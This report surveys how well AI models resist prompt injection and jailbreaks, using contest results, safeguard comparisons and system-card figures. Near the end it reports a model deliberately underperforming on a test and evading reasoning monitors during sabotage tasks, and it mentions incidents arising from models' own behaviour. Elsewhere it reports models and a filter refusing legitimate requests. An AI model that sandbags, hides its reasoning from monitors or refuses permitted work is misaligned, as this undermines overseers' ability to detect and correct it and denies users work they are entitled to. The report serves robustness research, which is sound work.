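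1 − (1 − p)^L

If each token independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake is about 1% over 100 tokens and 80% over 16,000. This calculation doesn't apply to the final answer, because the model can detect a mistake in its reasoning and leave it out of the answer.

The risk from visible reasoning depends on what the attacker wants. Wu and colleagues see a real danger when the reasoning reveals a password or how to make a weapon. They are less concerned about planted instructions, because an attacker who wants to control the model's answer gains little if those instructions affect only the reasoning.

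Hiding the reasoning removes much of this risk, but two problems remain. Some models use tools while they reason, so a mistake in the reasoning can have consequences before the model finishes. Wu and colleagues simulated this with models that can't call tools, and one model's resistance fell from 100% to about 87% as its reasoning grew longer. Attackers can also sometimes get a model to reveal hidden reasoning. In a contest run by the security company Gray Swan, participants succeeded at least ten times with each of OpenAI's two models, in fewer than 8,000 attempts.

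Longer reasoning is one of the better examples of capability and robustness rising together, as long as the task has clear rules and the reasoning stays private. If a developer shows users how the model reached its answer, attackers can read the same text, so transparency and vulnerability are coupled.

### Prompt injection in current models

Gray Swan also collects attacks from its public contests, and developers use them to test how well agents resist prompt injection. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes results for models from several companies. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a separate run using 1,810 attacks from contests held in the first half of 2026. The table shows the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds.

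| Model | Figures quoted by Schneier on Security | OpenAI's figures |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% | |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | | 8.5% |

GPT-5.6 Sol got different results in the two runs, so the columns aren't directly comparable, and the table can't show how far Astra is behind Opus 5. Within a column, the differences between companies are larger than most differences between one company's models. GPT-5.6 Sol did barely better than its predecessor. General ability alone explains this pattern poorly, and the companies' training methods and safeguards probably matter more.

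Results also depend on which attacks are used. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in Peters-Gill and colleagues' test of cooperating agents, but here attackers succeeded against it about a fifth of the time within 15 attempts. Newer models may also have an advantage, because the contests took place before Astra's release and participants presumably developed their attacks against older models.

Attack success also depends on the number of attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If each attempt had independently had a 4.7% chance of success, the figure for 100 attempts would have been about 99%, so some situations were evidently much harder to exploit than others. An attacker who can choose among many users or tasks can look for those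 that are easier to exploit.

### Better models and better safeguards

A lower attack success rate can come from the model, from filters and other safeguards around it, or from both. Anthropic separated the effects of the model and the safeguards in tests of Claude for Chrome, an agent that works in a web browser. An automated attacker combined many known techniques and tried them on each model with and without safeguards.

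| Model | Attack success, model alone | With improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 2.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 1.4% |

Without the safeguards, Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 were equally resistant to attack. Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, did slightly better than both, though the difference could be due to chance. Opus 4.5 reduced attack success by about 40% compared with Sonnet 4.5. The safeguards reduced it by 80% to 86% for every model, so in this test they mattered more than the choice of model.

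VentureBeat reports that in a later set of browser tests, without safeguards, attacks succeeded in 50.7% of attempts against Claude Sonnet 4.6, 31.5% against Opus 4.8 and 5.9% against Mythos Preview. The first two rates are far higher than those for the older models in the table, but these tests used different scenarios and probably stronger attacks, so the increase doesn't mean that the models had become easier to attack. With safeguards on, the rate for Opus 4.8 fell about sixtyfold to 0.5%, or to zero with reasoning switched off. The sixtyfold reduction is much larger than the difference between Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview without safeguards, which was about fivefold.

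The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. Opus 4.8 had also reached zero in 129 environments with its safeguards on, so a zero doesn't necessarily mean that the model itself can resist every attack. Zero successes would also be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a weakness in up to 2.3% of the situations the agent meets in use. That figure assumes the scenarios are a random sample of those situations, but attackers don't choose their targets at random.

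OpenAI attributes Astra's gains mainly to training against attacks. An automated attacker called GPT-Red looks for weaknesses, and Astra learns to resist the attacks GPT-Red finds while still completing legitimate tasks. In OpenAI's own test of instructions hidden in outside content, resistance rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so the failure rate fell to about an eighteenth of its earlier level. On Gray Swan's attacks, the failure rate over 15 attempts fell only to about a third of its earlier level. The measures differ, but one would expect a smaller gain on attacks from outside the company. The Gray Swan result also includes safeguards, so it doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the model itself.

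The evidence on jailbreaks is clearer, because OpenAI's system card reports tests of Astra without the classifiers that protect the public version. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older model, because attacker models wrote the prompts in the fixed jailbreak tests specifically to get past earlier GPT models. To check whether Astra had only learned to recognise familiar attacks, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker it had not used in training. OpenAI also reports gains against attackers that adapt over several messages.

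OpenAI changed Astra's general ability and its safety training together, so none of this shows that Astra resists attacks better because it is more intelligent. A cleaner test would be to train two copies of the same model, one with GPT-Red and one without, and repeat this at several levels of ability. The developer could then see how much resistance comes from ability and how much from safety training, and whether the same safety training works better in a more capable model.

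Refusals of harmless requests complicate the comparison further. OpenAI reports that Astra handles harmful requests more safely and also refuses fewer harmless ones. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 was much more reliable than Sonnet 4.6 at refusing malicious requests in a set of cybersecurity coding tests, but also more likely to refuse legitimate ones. Newer versions of Llama Guard, a separate filter, were easier to trick into blocking harmless requests.

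### Rarer attacks with larger consequences

Attack success rates don't measure how much damage a successful attack does. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. It is the first OpenAI model to reach the cyber capability level the company calls Critical. Someone who jailbreaks Astra, or takes control of an agent running on it, could gain much more than they would from an older model.

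The expected damage from an attack is its chance of success multiplied by the damage from one success. On Gray Swan's test, the chance fell from 27.0% to 8.5%, so the expected damage would be greater with Astra if one success did more than about 3.2 times as much harm as before. Nobody has measured that ratio. It probably differs greatly between tasks, since a better model adds little to the harm an agent can do if it can only summarise documents, but may add far more if the agent can run code on a company's servers. More people may also try to attack a model that can do more for them.

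Greater ability can also make a model harder to monitor. One way to catch a model misbehaving is to have another system monitor its written reasoning. OpenAI found that Astra has more control over this text than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include anything incriminating in it. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and it sometimes evaded the monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI also reports that Astra breaks safety and security rules less often overall. Astra is therefore harder to manipulate with prompts, but a monitor is less likely to notice if someone succeeds.

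Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 have the strongest cyber capabilities of any models it has released. It now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour as "low" instead of "very low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents during cybersecurity evaluations. Those incidents arose from the models' own behaviour, without an outside attacker.
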